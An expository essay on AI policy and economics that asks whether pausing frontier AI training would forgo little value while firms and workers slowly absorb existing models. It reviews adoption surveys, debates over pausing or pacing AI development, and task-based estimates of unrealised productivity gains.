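# Slow adoption of existing AI and the near-term cost of pausing frontier training

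## The argument that a pause would cost little while adoption catches up

A frontier training pause is a halt on training AI models more capable than the best existing ones, while existing models stay in use. Its supporters want it mainly for safety. The standard objection is that a pause would sacrifice a great deal of economic and scientific value. One reply is that the loss would be small at first, because the economy would still be catching up with existing models. Firms and public institutions use only part of what these models can do, and past technologies took years or decades to spread.

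### What stops when training stops

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the nodes of a neural network act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers set these weights. During pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This takes less computing power but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs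 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. Ordinary inference reads the model's weights without changing them, so a model that exists when training stops will perform as well a year later, provided somebody keeps paying for the chips, electricity and staff needed to serve it. Its knowledge of the world will become outdated. Developers now deal with that partly through further fine-tuning, which is a form of post-training, and partly by connecting models to databases of recent facts, which requires no training.

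Much can also improve while a model's weights stay fixed. Engineers can build a better harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "scaffolding"). They can also use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself surpass the best model, but during a pause it could continue to transfer existing capabilities to smaller, cheaper models.

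### A pause, a freeze and pacing

The narrowest policy is a pause on frontier training. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter specified that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. It called for research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, safe and reliable, which presupposes that post-training continues.

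A wider freeze would also stop post-training. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a December 2023 post from the research group AI Impacts, starts from a still broader ban on all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years. Taken literally, that would rule out better harnesses as well.

Pausing large training runs would do less to freeze AI capabilities now than when the letter was published. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs. A rule that stopped only the biggest pre-training runs would therefore leave developers much room to improve their models. It would forgo less value, but it would also prevent less of what the pause was meant to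 prevent. A rule based on capability would cover any post-training that made a model more capable than the best existing one. However, new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, so developers could not always know beforehand whether a training run would break the rule.

Pacing AI development means slowing it without halting it. The term spread in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, took this to mean slowing progress towards AI research that needs no human researchers. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads the leading AI developer Anthropic, proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that companies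 in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently as agents and so gave safety researchers little to study, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

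Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), again called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. The legislation he outlined includes a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes this as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic had also put off pre-training its own next model by at least six weeks. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, think this falls well short and have proposed an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

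Delays of six weeks or ninety days would sacrifice few benefits on almost any theory of adoption. The argument from slow adoption matters for longer pauses, and only one of Amodei's objections, the one about benefits, concerns what a pause would forgo. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the point about authoritarian states as an objection to an American pause that China does not join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, his case would have to rest on the other two objections. As an example of the benefits, Amodei writes in his September essay that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument from slow adoption does not address losses of that kind, because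 better use of existing models cannot supply a treatment that only a future model could find.

### The argument in four premises

The value at stake in adoption is the backlog, which is the yearly value that existing models could create if users fully absorbed them, minus the value they create now. Absorption is what an organization does to turn an available technology into realized value, including changing its work, skills and systems.

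1. Existing models hold a large backlog of value.
2. The backlog persists because absorption is slow, not because the models fall short.
3. Absorption would continue during a pause.
4. Models trained in that time would have added little before the pause ended, and the later loss is small or recoverable.

It follows that a frontier training pause would forgo little value in the near term.

Most people who make the argument focus on premises 1 to 3, which do not establish the conclusion by themselves. They imply that the value of AI would keep rising during a pause, but the value forgone each year is the value realized without a pause minus the value realized with one. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms draw 10 units of value a year from AI today and would draw 20 in the second year of a pause. The forgone value in that year is 1 unit if they would have drawn 21 without the pause, and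 10 units if they would have drawn 30. Premises 1 to 3 could be true in either case, and only premise 4 rules out the larger loss.

Premise 4 in turn depends on premise 2. If firms are slow to adopt AI because reorganizing their work takes time, a better model released next spring will mostly go unused at first. But if they are slow because the models make too many mistakes to be trusted with the work, a pause delays the improvement they are waiting for. The argument tends to omit an intermediate case, in which organizational change is the main obstacle but a new model still speeds up adoption because it is easier to absorb. It could, for example, cope better with untidy data or need less supervision. The length of the pause also matters, since the benefits lost by not training new models have more time to accumulate over five years than over six months.

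### From the "AI summer" to the business press

The idea already appeared in the 2023 letter, whose signatories wrote near the end that humanity, having built powerful AI systems, could now enjoy an "AI summer" in which to reap the rewards and give society a chance to adapt. That passage contains premise 1 and something like premise 3. It doesn't estimate what the absent models would have been worth, though perhaps a six-month pause didn't require an estimate. Later events show how much the length of a pause matters. Reasoning systems, which work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, and agents that carry out software tasks with limited oversight came after GPT-4. A six-month halt in 2023 might have delayed them by months, but waiting until the economy had absorbed GPT-4 would have delayed them far longer.

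By January 2026, AI companies were themselves emphasizing the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) called this gap "capability overhang". According to the company, the typical ChatGPT power user used seven times as much computing power as the typical user. In a report that month, OpenAI said the overhang was widening and argued from the history of steam engines and semiconductors that the biggest gains come from everyday use at scale, not from invention alone. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had heard the term repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Fidji Simo also argued that the bottleneck is users, not models.

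None of this was a case for a pause. The companies asserted premises 1 and 2 while training their next models, and a vendor has an obvious interest in telling customers that disappointing results come from shallow use of its product. Independent writers have also accepted that adoption is slow without accepting the argument's conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, yet they oppose drastic interventions.

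Amodei's first essay brought the observation and the policy together. A few days later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, contrasted the case for slowing AI down with the complaint that adoption is already far too slow. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, said that most enterprise customers do not use the most advanced models anyway and would not stop adopting AI if newer ones were unavailable. This is premise 3 and part of premise 4. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, thought it made economic sense for developers to advance only as fast as the market can absorb. Mikhailov also saw a financial motive for the laboratories, since training costs billions and a slower race would help their margins before they sell shares to the public.

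The same article also cites evidence against this argument. According to an index by Ramp, the top 1 per cent of businesses account for the vast majority of the model companies' enterprise revenue. If a few heavy users buy most of the output, the typical firm's use of AI is a poor guide to the benefits that a pause would delay. The heavy users may be close to the limit of what existing models can do, in which case they would use a better one immediately.

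The National printed the fullest business version of the argument in October 2026. It argued that even if frontier development paused dramatically tomorrow, companies would still have an "enormous backlog" of valuable opportunities in customer service, software, finance, procurement and elsewhere. AI use at work is wide but shallow, which the article attributes to organizations' need to connect models to their own data, redesign workflows and train staff to delegate. As evidence, it cites a randomised study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on code they knew well when they could use AI tools of early 2025. The National blames organizational bottlenecks for this, but that explanation fits poorly with individual programmers working on familiar code. Lack of practice with the tools may explain some of the slowdown. The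 tools could also have been not yet good enough, which would count against premise 2.

The business commentary contains no number for premise 4. Charlie_Guthmann (2026) had asked for one on 1 September in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, saying he had not seen great analysis of the question. His forum post imagines that frontier training stops, or slows heavily, and that the weights of models at the level of Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra are open to all. Teams may still fine-tune these models each year with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power used in the original training. They may also improve harnesses and programming interfaces, set up new company structures and workflows, and run data centres more efficiently. He then asks how much this would lower the growth of GDP and of capabilities over one year, five years and longer.

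Guthmann's scenario falls between a frontier training pause and a wider freeze, because it rations post-training without forbidding it. Its open weights could also speed up adoption by making the best models cheaper and easier to adapt, so an estimate for the scenario would mix the cost of the halt with the gain from openness. The useful part of the question is that it separates GDP from capabilities, since a halt could immediately and sharply cut capability growth while GDP barely changed for a year or two.

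### Two meanings of "overhang"

OpenAI's term "capability overhang" means nearly the same thing as the backlog, but in debates about pausing AI, "overhang" usually has another meaning. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) used it for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. In the related idea of a compute overhang, chips keep improving during a pause, and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can immediately train much larger models, and capabilities jump. This is a safety concern because researchers and society would have less time to get used to each new level of capability.

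AI Impacts looked for technologies that had stalled and then quickly returned to their old trend, using 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries on technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. It found no good example. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when war broke out. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and between 1963 and 1965 jet-powered cars pushed the record up very fast, though not quite to the old trend. AI Impacts suggests that temporary bans tend to last or to leave strict rules behind, that investors and talented people move elsewhere, and that chips would improve more slowly if AI developers bought fewer of them. The evidence is thin, because few valuable technologies have gone through an imposed halt that later ended completely.

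Firms shrink the backlog as they adopt existing models, whereas a compute overhang would grow with the length of the pause. Both bear on premise 4's claim that the later loss is recoverable. If developers return to the old trend soon after a pause, most of the loss ends there. If they only resume at the old rate, a two-year pause makes every later model two years late, and the loss continues for as long as better models keep adding value. AI Impacts thinks progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, which would make a dangerous jump less likely but also make it harder to recover the loss. A supporter of a pause who expects both a smooth restart and a quick recovery would have to explain how capabilities could return to trend without rising unusually fast.

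## How far firms and workers have absorbed existing AI

The backlog in premise 1 is the difference between two amounts of value, and nobody measures either directly. The evidence comes mostly from surveys, which measure three things that people often confuse: whether a firm uses AI at all, how much of its work it uses AI for (its depth of use), and how this affects output, wages or profit. A company where one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts as an adopter, and so does a company where AI agents write most of the software. The backlog can therefore be large even when the adoption rate is high, or small when the rate is low, if the firms that don't use AI have little use for it.

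### Why one survey finds 18 per cent and another 89

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a representative sample of American firms about AI. Until October 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and his co-authors show that this wording missed much of firms' AI use. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, only about 21 per cent use it in production, against 35 per cent in marketing and sales and 31 per cent in organizing business processes. When the Census Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" in November 2025, the measured rate jumped from about 10 per cent to 17, though firms had not suddenly taken up AI that month. Several early papers had read the old figures of 5 to 7 per cent as a sign that AI was spreading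 slowly among firms, but much of that apparent slowness came from the wording of the question.

The rate has risen slowly under the new wording. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), it stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, and use grew only among firms with at least 20 employees. Census data charted in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* show that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI in August. Since most firms are small, the overall rate was probably a little above a fifth.

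The consultancy McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found a far higher rate, with 89 per cent of respondents' organizations regularly using AI in at least one business function. The two surveys cover very different populations, and the Census Bureau's headline rate counts a firm with three employees as much as one with 100,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special supplement to the Census survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted figure was 50 to 60 per cent.

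McKinsey's sample leans towards large firms. Of the 1,719 people in 97 countries who answered its online questionnaire, 36 per cent work for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which does not correct for employer size. People whose organizations use AI may also be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

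Wording probably explains part of the remaining gap. The official European survey shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them. In Europe the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Bick and his co-authors applied the European pattern to the American production figure for early 2025 and predicted that 34 per cent of firms would use AI for any purpose, twice the share the reworded Census question found. They suspect that a single general question with a few examples still misses a good deal of use. Consistent with this, Bonney and colleagues found that workers use AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms report using it in a business function. Some managers evidently don't count their staff's use of chatbots, or don't know about it.

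The employment-weighted figures are more useful for the argument about a pause, because the value at stake depends on how much work the adopters do. Firms that use AI employ about a third of American workers, or about two-fifths if use by individual workers counts. The 18 per cent figure is weak evidence of an enormous backlog, because most of the firms in it are very small.

### Faster than the personal computer

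Surveys of individuals show AI spreading quickly. In Equitable Growth's column *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick and three co-authors report that the share of American adults under 65 using generative AI rose from 45 per cent in August 2024 to 62 per cent in May 2026, and the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 per cent. Gallup found a higher share of workers, 52 per cent, using AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, lists a survey by Hartley and co-authors that shows work use falling.

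The usual comparison of generative AI with the internet and the personal computer counts from each technology's first mass-market product. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the internet had reached 20 per cent after two years and the personal computer 20 per cent after three. Bick and his co-authors now put the August 2024 figure at 45 per cent, which would widen the lead. The lead is much smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* puts generative AI use at 28 per cent of workers after two years, against 25 per cent for personal computers after three.

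The comparison with the personal computer favors AI in one respect, because early users of AI have committed much less. A personal computer was an expensive machine that somebody had to buy and install, whereas a chatbot costs little or nothing to try and runs on devices people already own. Still, the comparison rules out the simplest explanation for slow adoption, that most people have yet to encounter the technology.

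Fast adoption has a drawback for supporters of a pause. The sooner users catch up with existing models, the sooner they run out of improvements to make with them, and the sooner a pause would start to hold them back. The argument that a pause would sacrifice little in the near term holds only if adoption is slow enough that users still have improvements left to make when the pause ends.

In some surveys of executives, the share of firms using AI has little further to rise. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms actively use AI. In a later round, which covered seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4 per cent of firms on net expected to go from using no AI to using some over three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy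 Lab. Firms in most of the countries forecast a decline in their use of generative AI. If these executives are right, most further absorption will have to happen inside firms that already use AI.

### How much of the work AI touches

Workers use AI for a much smaller share of their work than the adoption rates suggest. Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track its use quarterly through the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 per cent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but AI assisted only 6.3 per cent of all work hours. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2 per cent of all hours. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2 per cent had used it in the previous week, and at about that time AI assisted 4.1 per cent of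 hours and saved an estimated 1.6 per cent.

These figures imply that, if weekly users work average hours, AI assisted about 15 per cent of their working time in 2024 and about 16 per cent in 2026. About three-quarters of the increase in assisted hours therefore came from additional users, and the rest from a rise in assisted time per user. The time saved per assisted hour fell from about 23 minutes to about 21. This small fall means little, because the figures are rough self-reports and newer users, who may be less skilled or have less suitable work, may have lowered the average. But models improved greatly in those two years, and if the time saved per assisted hour had risen a lot as a result, the figures should have shown it.

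Few people use AI every day. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 10 per cent of employed Americans used it every workday in late 2024 and another 17 per cent on some workdays. Gallup found that 15 per cent of workers used AI daily in the second quarter of 2026. Among people who use AI at work or elsewhere, about a quarter use it daily and nearly 90 per cent weekly.

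The most detailed evidence on depth comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind the Equitable Growth column. For each respondent's occupation, the researchers took the ten most important tasks from ONET, a US government database of about 2,000 work activities. They asked which of these tasks the respondent performed, and then which of those AI regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

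They call the result "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70 per cent in only 16 per cent of occupations. Among workers who perform a given task, the share using AI for it exceeds half in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks and never exceeds 70 per cent. The highest shares are for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3 per cent) and preparing research reports (60.7 per cent).

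For nearly every task, some people use AI and others doing the same task do not. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Workers with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks, and those whose jobs suit AI are also more likely to use it outside work. The economists infer that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, after which people apply it more widely. If so, use will grow as people gain experience, which would support premise 3. However, the tracker shows only a small rise in assisted time per user, which suggests that this growth is slow or that beginners are lowering the average.

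Firms show a similar pattern. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. In McKinsey's sample, 22 per cent of adopters are experimenting, 34 per cent are running pilots and 44 per cent have begun to scale AI across the organization, up from 38 per cent in 2025. Since 89 per cent of the sample use AI, only about 39 per cent of all respondents' organizations have got past the pilot stage, even though the sample leans towards big companies.

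AI agents have spread less than chatbots. Forty per cent of McKinsey's respondents at organizations with revenues of at least $1 billion said they were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Smaller organizations stayed at 22 per cent. These figures overstate the depth of adoption, because they count organizations that are scaling agents in only one function. For any single function, such as IT, marketing or human resources, at most 12 per cent of respondents reported scaled agents. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 corporate executives, likewise describe adoption at most firms as shallow and consisting mostly of buying subscriptions.

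### A few very heavy users

Spending on AI varies enormously between firms. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, has data on what more than 70,000 businesses pay for AI. According to TechInformed, Ramp's summer 2026 report found that the top 1 per cent of adopters spent a median of $7,401 per employee per month, while the median adopter spent $12. In July, 56 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI, about three times the Census rate, probably because its customers are not typical American firms.

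PYMNTS reported that the top 1 per cent of firms supply most of the model companies' enterprise revenue. The spending figures make this plausible but don't prove it. If all firms were the same size, and the top 1 per cent each spent $7,401 per employee while the rest spent $12, the top 1 per cent would account for about 86 per cent of the total. Many firms below the top 1 per cent must spend far more than $12, which lowers the share. The share also depends on how large the biggest spenders are, because a start-up with ten employees adds little to a model company's revenue even if it spends heavily per head.

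It is also uncertain how much of this spending represents absorption. Ramp counts payments for cloud computing on AI chips along with chatbot subscriptions, so a business that builds AI products for others can look like an extremely heavy user. Some of the value then goes to its customers, who may appear in the data as light users. Falling prices complicate comparisons over time, because a firm could pay less than before and still use more. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published after a dip in AI spending in the late summer of 2026, put the effective price of a million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) at $0.68, down 41 per cent since March.

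With these reservations, the concentration of spending supports premise 1 for most firms and weakens it for a few. A business that spends $12 a month per employee is probably not near the limit of what existing models can do for it, but one that spends $7,401 may be.

### What users have to show for it

If existing models can provide a lot of value, the firms and workers that use them most should be visibly better off. So far, there is only weak evidence that they are.

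In McKinsey's survey, 37 per cent of respondents said AI had made some contribution to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, a standard measure of operating profit. That share was essentially the same as in 2025, although more organizations had moved beyond pilots. Only about 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and described its impact as significant, a share that also hadn't changed. Because both figures count organizations, they can miss growth in the size of AI's contribution. For example, neither would change if that contribution rose from 1 per cent of earnings to 4 at one company. By contrast, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Some of those gains may not have reached company earnings, and respondents may also have perceived gains that didn't occur.

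About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. An earlier version of the paper, by Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), put the share at over 80 per cent. Over the next three years, the executives expect AI on average to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut jobs by 0.7 per cent. They were presumably not assuming a pause, so these forecasts include any effects they expect from new models. They may be poor judges, since they use AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. But if they are right about their own firms, the amount of the backlog that businesses will manage to use within three years is small.

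Other executives report better results. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, an earlier version of the study by Baslandze and colleagues, found gains in labour productivity that were largest in finance and high-skill services. Executives expected these gains to strengthen during 2026. The newer version describes a productivity paradox, in which a technology spreads before the gains appear in the figures, and attributes this to a probable delay in revenue. That explanation suggests a large backlog of unrealised gains, but it is an interpretation of why gains are missing and cannot establish how large they will be.

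*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, avoids some of the limits of self-reports by linking survey answers to administrative records of pay and hours. Its two surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, covered a total of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed for adopters with how they changed for similar workers who did not adopt AI. If both groups would have followed the same path without AI, any gap that opens after adoption is the effect of AI.

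*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, as revised in March 2026, rules out chatbot effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings or recorded hours two years after the tools' launch, for both individual workers and whole workplaces. The confidence intervals are narrow enough to make the finding of no effect informative. The result also holds for the groups in which a backlog would be smallest: intensive users, early adopters, workplaces that had invested substantially, and workers who reported large gains. Employers had nevertheless created new tasks, such as overseeing AI output and integrating it with other systems, and some adopters had moved to better-paid occupations, though too few to shift average earnings.

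Earnings and hours do not measure output. A Danish employee who finishes reports faster may write better ones, take on more work at the same salary, or rest, and none of this would appear in the registers. The gain could also go to the employer as profit or to customers as lower prices. The adoption surveys ended in 2024, before agents were in wide use, so the study provides little evidence about the best models of 2026. It is strong evidence that early chatbots did not quickly change workers' earnings or hours, but weaker evidence about the value the chatbots created.

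Industry figures are a little more encouraging. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries with more AI use have recently had faster productivity growth, to a similar degree in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Industries such as software and finance might have adopted AI early and would have grown faster anyway. Bonney and colleagues found a correlation between a firm's commercial performance and the breadth of its AI use, but AI might not be the cause there either, since successful firms can better afford to experiment.

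### Unused access and unused value

The surveys support one part of premise 1 well. Existing AI is available to nearly everyone in rich countries who works at a screen, and most of them use it for little or none of their work. Even by the employment-weighted and worker-based figures, which are least favourable to the premise, more than nine-tenths of American work hours involve no AI assistance.

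AI would not necessarily be worth much in those hours, many of which are spent on work that current models cannot do. Only 5.3 per cent of animal caretakers use AI, and Bick and colleagues found no reported use of it for driving trucks. Other cases are hard to classify. Common measures of exposure, which rate how well a job's tasks suit AI, predict that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use it, but 16.8 per cent do. The gap could mean that many secretaries would benefit from AI but have not yet adopted it. It could also reflect privacy rules and the consequences of errors, which workers know about but exposure scores leave out.

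The best sign of unused value in these data is that some people use AI for a task while others do the same task without it. If 40 per cent of those who analyse data for trends did so without AI while the rest found it useful, the technology evidently could do something for that task. But people choose whether to use AI, and those who already do may have the most to gain, so extending their results to everyone else could overstate the unused value. The Danish data also give reason for caution, since they show no effect on pay or hours even among the keenest users. The surveys don't measure the value of an additional hour of use by somebody who does not yet use AI, and estimating it takes experiments or a model of the economy.

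## How much value existing models could still add

To work out how large the backlog is, researchers need figures for both realized and potential value. They can approximate realized value by asking AI users how much time it saves them. They have to estimate potential value, because no economy has made full use of the existing models.

Economists usually estimate how much value AI could add by dividing the economy's work into tasks, such as drafting a contract or checking an invoice. They judge which tasks AI can speed up and by how much, then add up the savings, giving more weight to tasks on which employers spend more.

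### Turning saved time into output

The simplest version of the calculation multiplies the share of work that AI can help with by the proportion of labour it saves on that work and by labour's share of the economy's total costs. The last factor is needed because wages are only part of production costs. If AI saves 1 per cent of all working time and wages make up 60 per cent of costs, total costs fall by 0.6 per cent, and the economy can produce about 0.6 per cent more with the same labour and capital. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. The calculation rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement in one task raises total output by the size of the improvement times the task's share of total costs.

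Suppose AI could assist 20 per cent of work and save 30 per cent of the labour on it, and that labour's share of output is 0.6. The potential value is then 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.6, or 3.6 per cent of output. If AI now assists 6 per cent of work with the same saving, the realized value is 0.06 × 0.30 × 0.6, or about 1.1 per cent. The backlog is the difference between the two, about 2.5 per cent of output. American output exceeds $30 trillion a year, according to Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, so this backlog would be worth about $750 billion a year.

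The figures for current use are close to those from Bick and his colleagues' tracker, in which AI assisted 6.3 per cent of work hours and saved about 21 minutes in each of them. Work that takes 60 minutes with AI would have taken about 81 without it, a saving of 26 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is much less certain, because it includes work for which people do not yet use AI.

The table changes one input at a time. All results are percentages of output.

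| Case | Potential | Realized | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| AI could assist 10% of work | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| AI could assist 40% of work | 7.2 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Saving of 14% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Saving of 56% | 6.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Labour share of 0.64 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| AI now assists 10% of work | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Saving of 30% on work now assisted, 15% on the rest | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

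The share of work that AI could assist affects only potential value, so any error in it directly changes the backlog. Halving the share removes about 70 per cent of the backlog. A change in the saving raises or lowers potential and realized value together. The 14 and 56 per cent figures are the lowest and highest positive savings among the randomised trials that Anthropic lists, though Anthropic notes that some trials found AI made people slower. The labour share matters least because its plausible values are close together.

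The case in the bottom row is the most relevant to premise 1. People probably adopt AI first where it helps them most, so the next hour of use would save less than the average hour does now. If the saving on the remaining work is half as large, the backlog is also half as large, even with present use unchanged. But the saving could also be larger, because much present use is shallow. A company that rebuilt its whole claims process around AI might save far more per hour than an employee who uses a chatbot to polish emails.

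This calculation covers only labour saved on existing tasks. It doesn't subtract the cost of running the models or of reorganizing the work, and it doesn't add the value of new products, better quality or faster research. It also leaves out what AI does for people at home, most of which falls outside GDP.

### A low estimate from 2024

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who used the task-based method in 2024. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026), a blog post that compares his inputs with Anthropic's, gives his result as 0.06 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or about 0.6 per cent over a decade. Acemoglu and Anthropic both find that AI reaches tasks accounting for roughly 18 to 20 per cent of total wages, but they differ on how much AI speeds up those tasks. In the laboratory experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate, people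 worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, whereas Anthropic's data from real use imply 9 to 12 times as fast.

This one difference doesn't quite explain the whole gap in the results, although Adhikari says it does. Working 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast saves 17 to 37 per cent of the time. If that saving applies to 19 per cent of wages, and labour receives 0.6 of output, it is worth 1.9 to 4.3 per cent of output, which is three to seven times Acemoglu's figure. The rest of the gap arises because Acemoglu was forecasting a decade of adoption, so he counted only the tasks he expected firms to find profitable to automate in that time. The backlog may include some of the tasks he left out, since a task that firms would automate in fifteen years has unused value today. It excludes tasks that will never repay the cost of automating them.

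Workers report that AI already saves them 2.2 per cent of all hours. At a labour share of 0.6, that is worth 1.3 per cent of output, about twice the gain Acemoglu forecast for ten years. Either his forecast was too low, which would not be surprising since it was based on the models of 2024, or much of the reported saving has not turned into output. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, given the Danish pay records and the many executives who see no effect on productivity.

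### What Claude's conversations imply

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that the models then available could raise annual growth in American labour productivity (output per hour worked) by 1.8 percentage points for ten years, roughly doubling its recent rate. It sampled 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80 per cent.

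Anthropic then matched the conversations to tasks in the government's O*NET database and had Claude estimate how much of each occupation's time goes to each task. Claude estimated, for instance, that programmers spend 23 per cent of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic weighted the savings by each occupation's share of national wages and assumed no saving on tasks that did not appear in the sample. Software developers account for 19 per cent of the total gain.

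The 1.8 points a year represent a one-time rise in productivity that Anthropic assumed would be spread over ten years. If adoption took only five, growth would be twice as fast for half as long, and the potential gain would be the same. Multiplying the 1.8 points by ten years gives the total rise, and multiplying that by the labour share removes the effect of the extra investment that Anthropic expects to accompany adoption. The result is 10.8 per cent of output, three times the 3.6 per cent in the worked case.

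Much of that difference comes from the 80 per cent saving, and some from the formula. In the simple product, an 80 per cent saving counts as 0.8, whereas Anthropic takes the logarithm of the speed-up, which is 1.6 for a task done five times as fast. The simple product is roughly right if people do as much of each task as before and spread the freed time over all their work. The logarithm is right if they do five times as much of the faster task. A programmer with a long list of features to build might do that, but someone who writes one monthly report will not.

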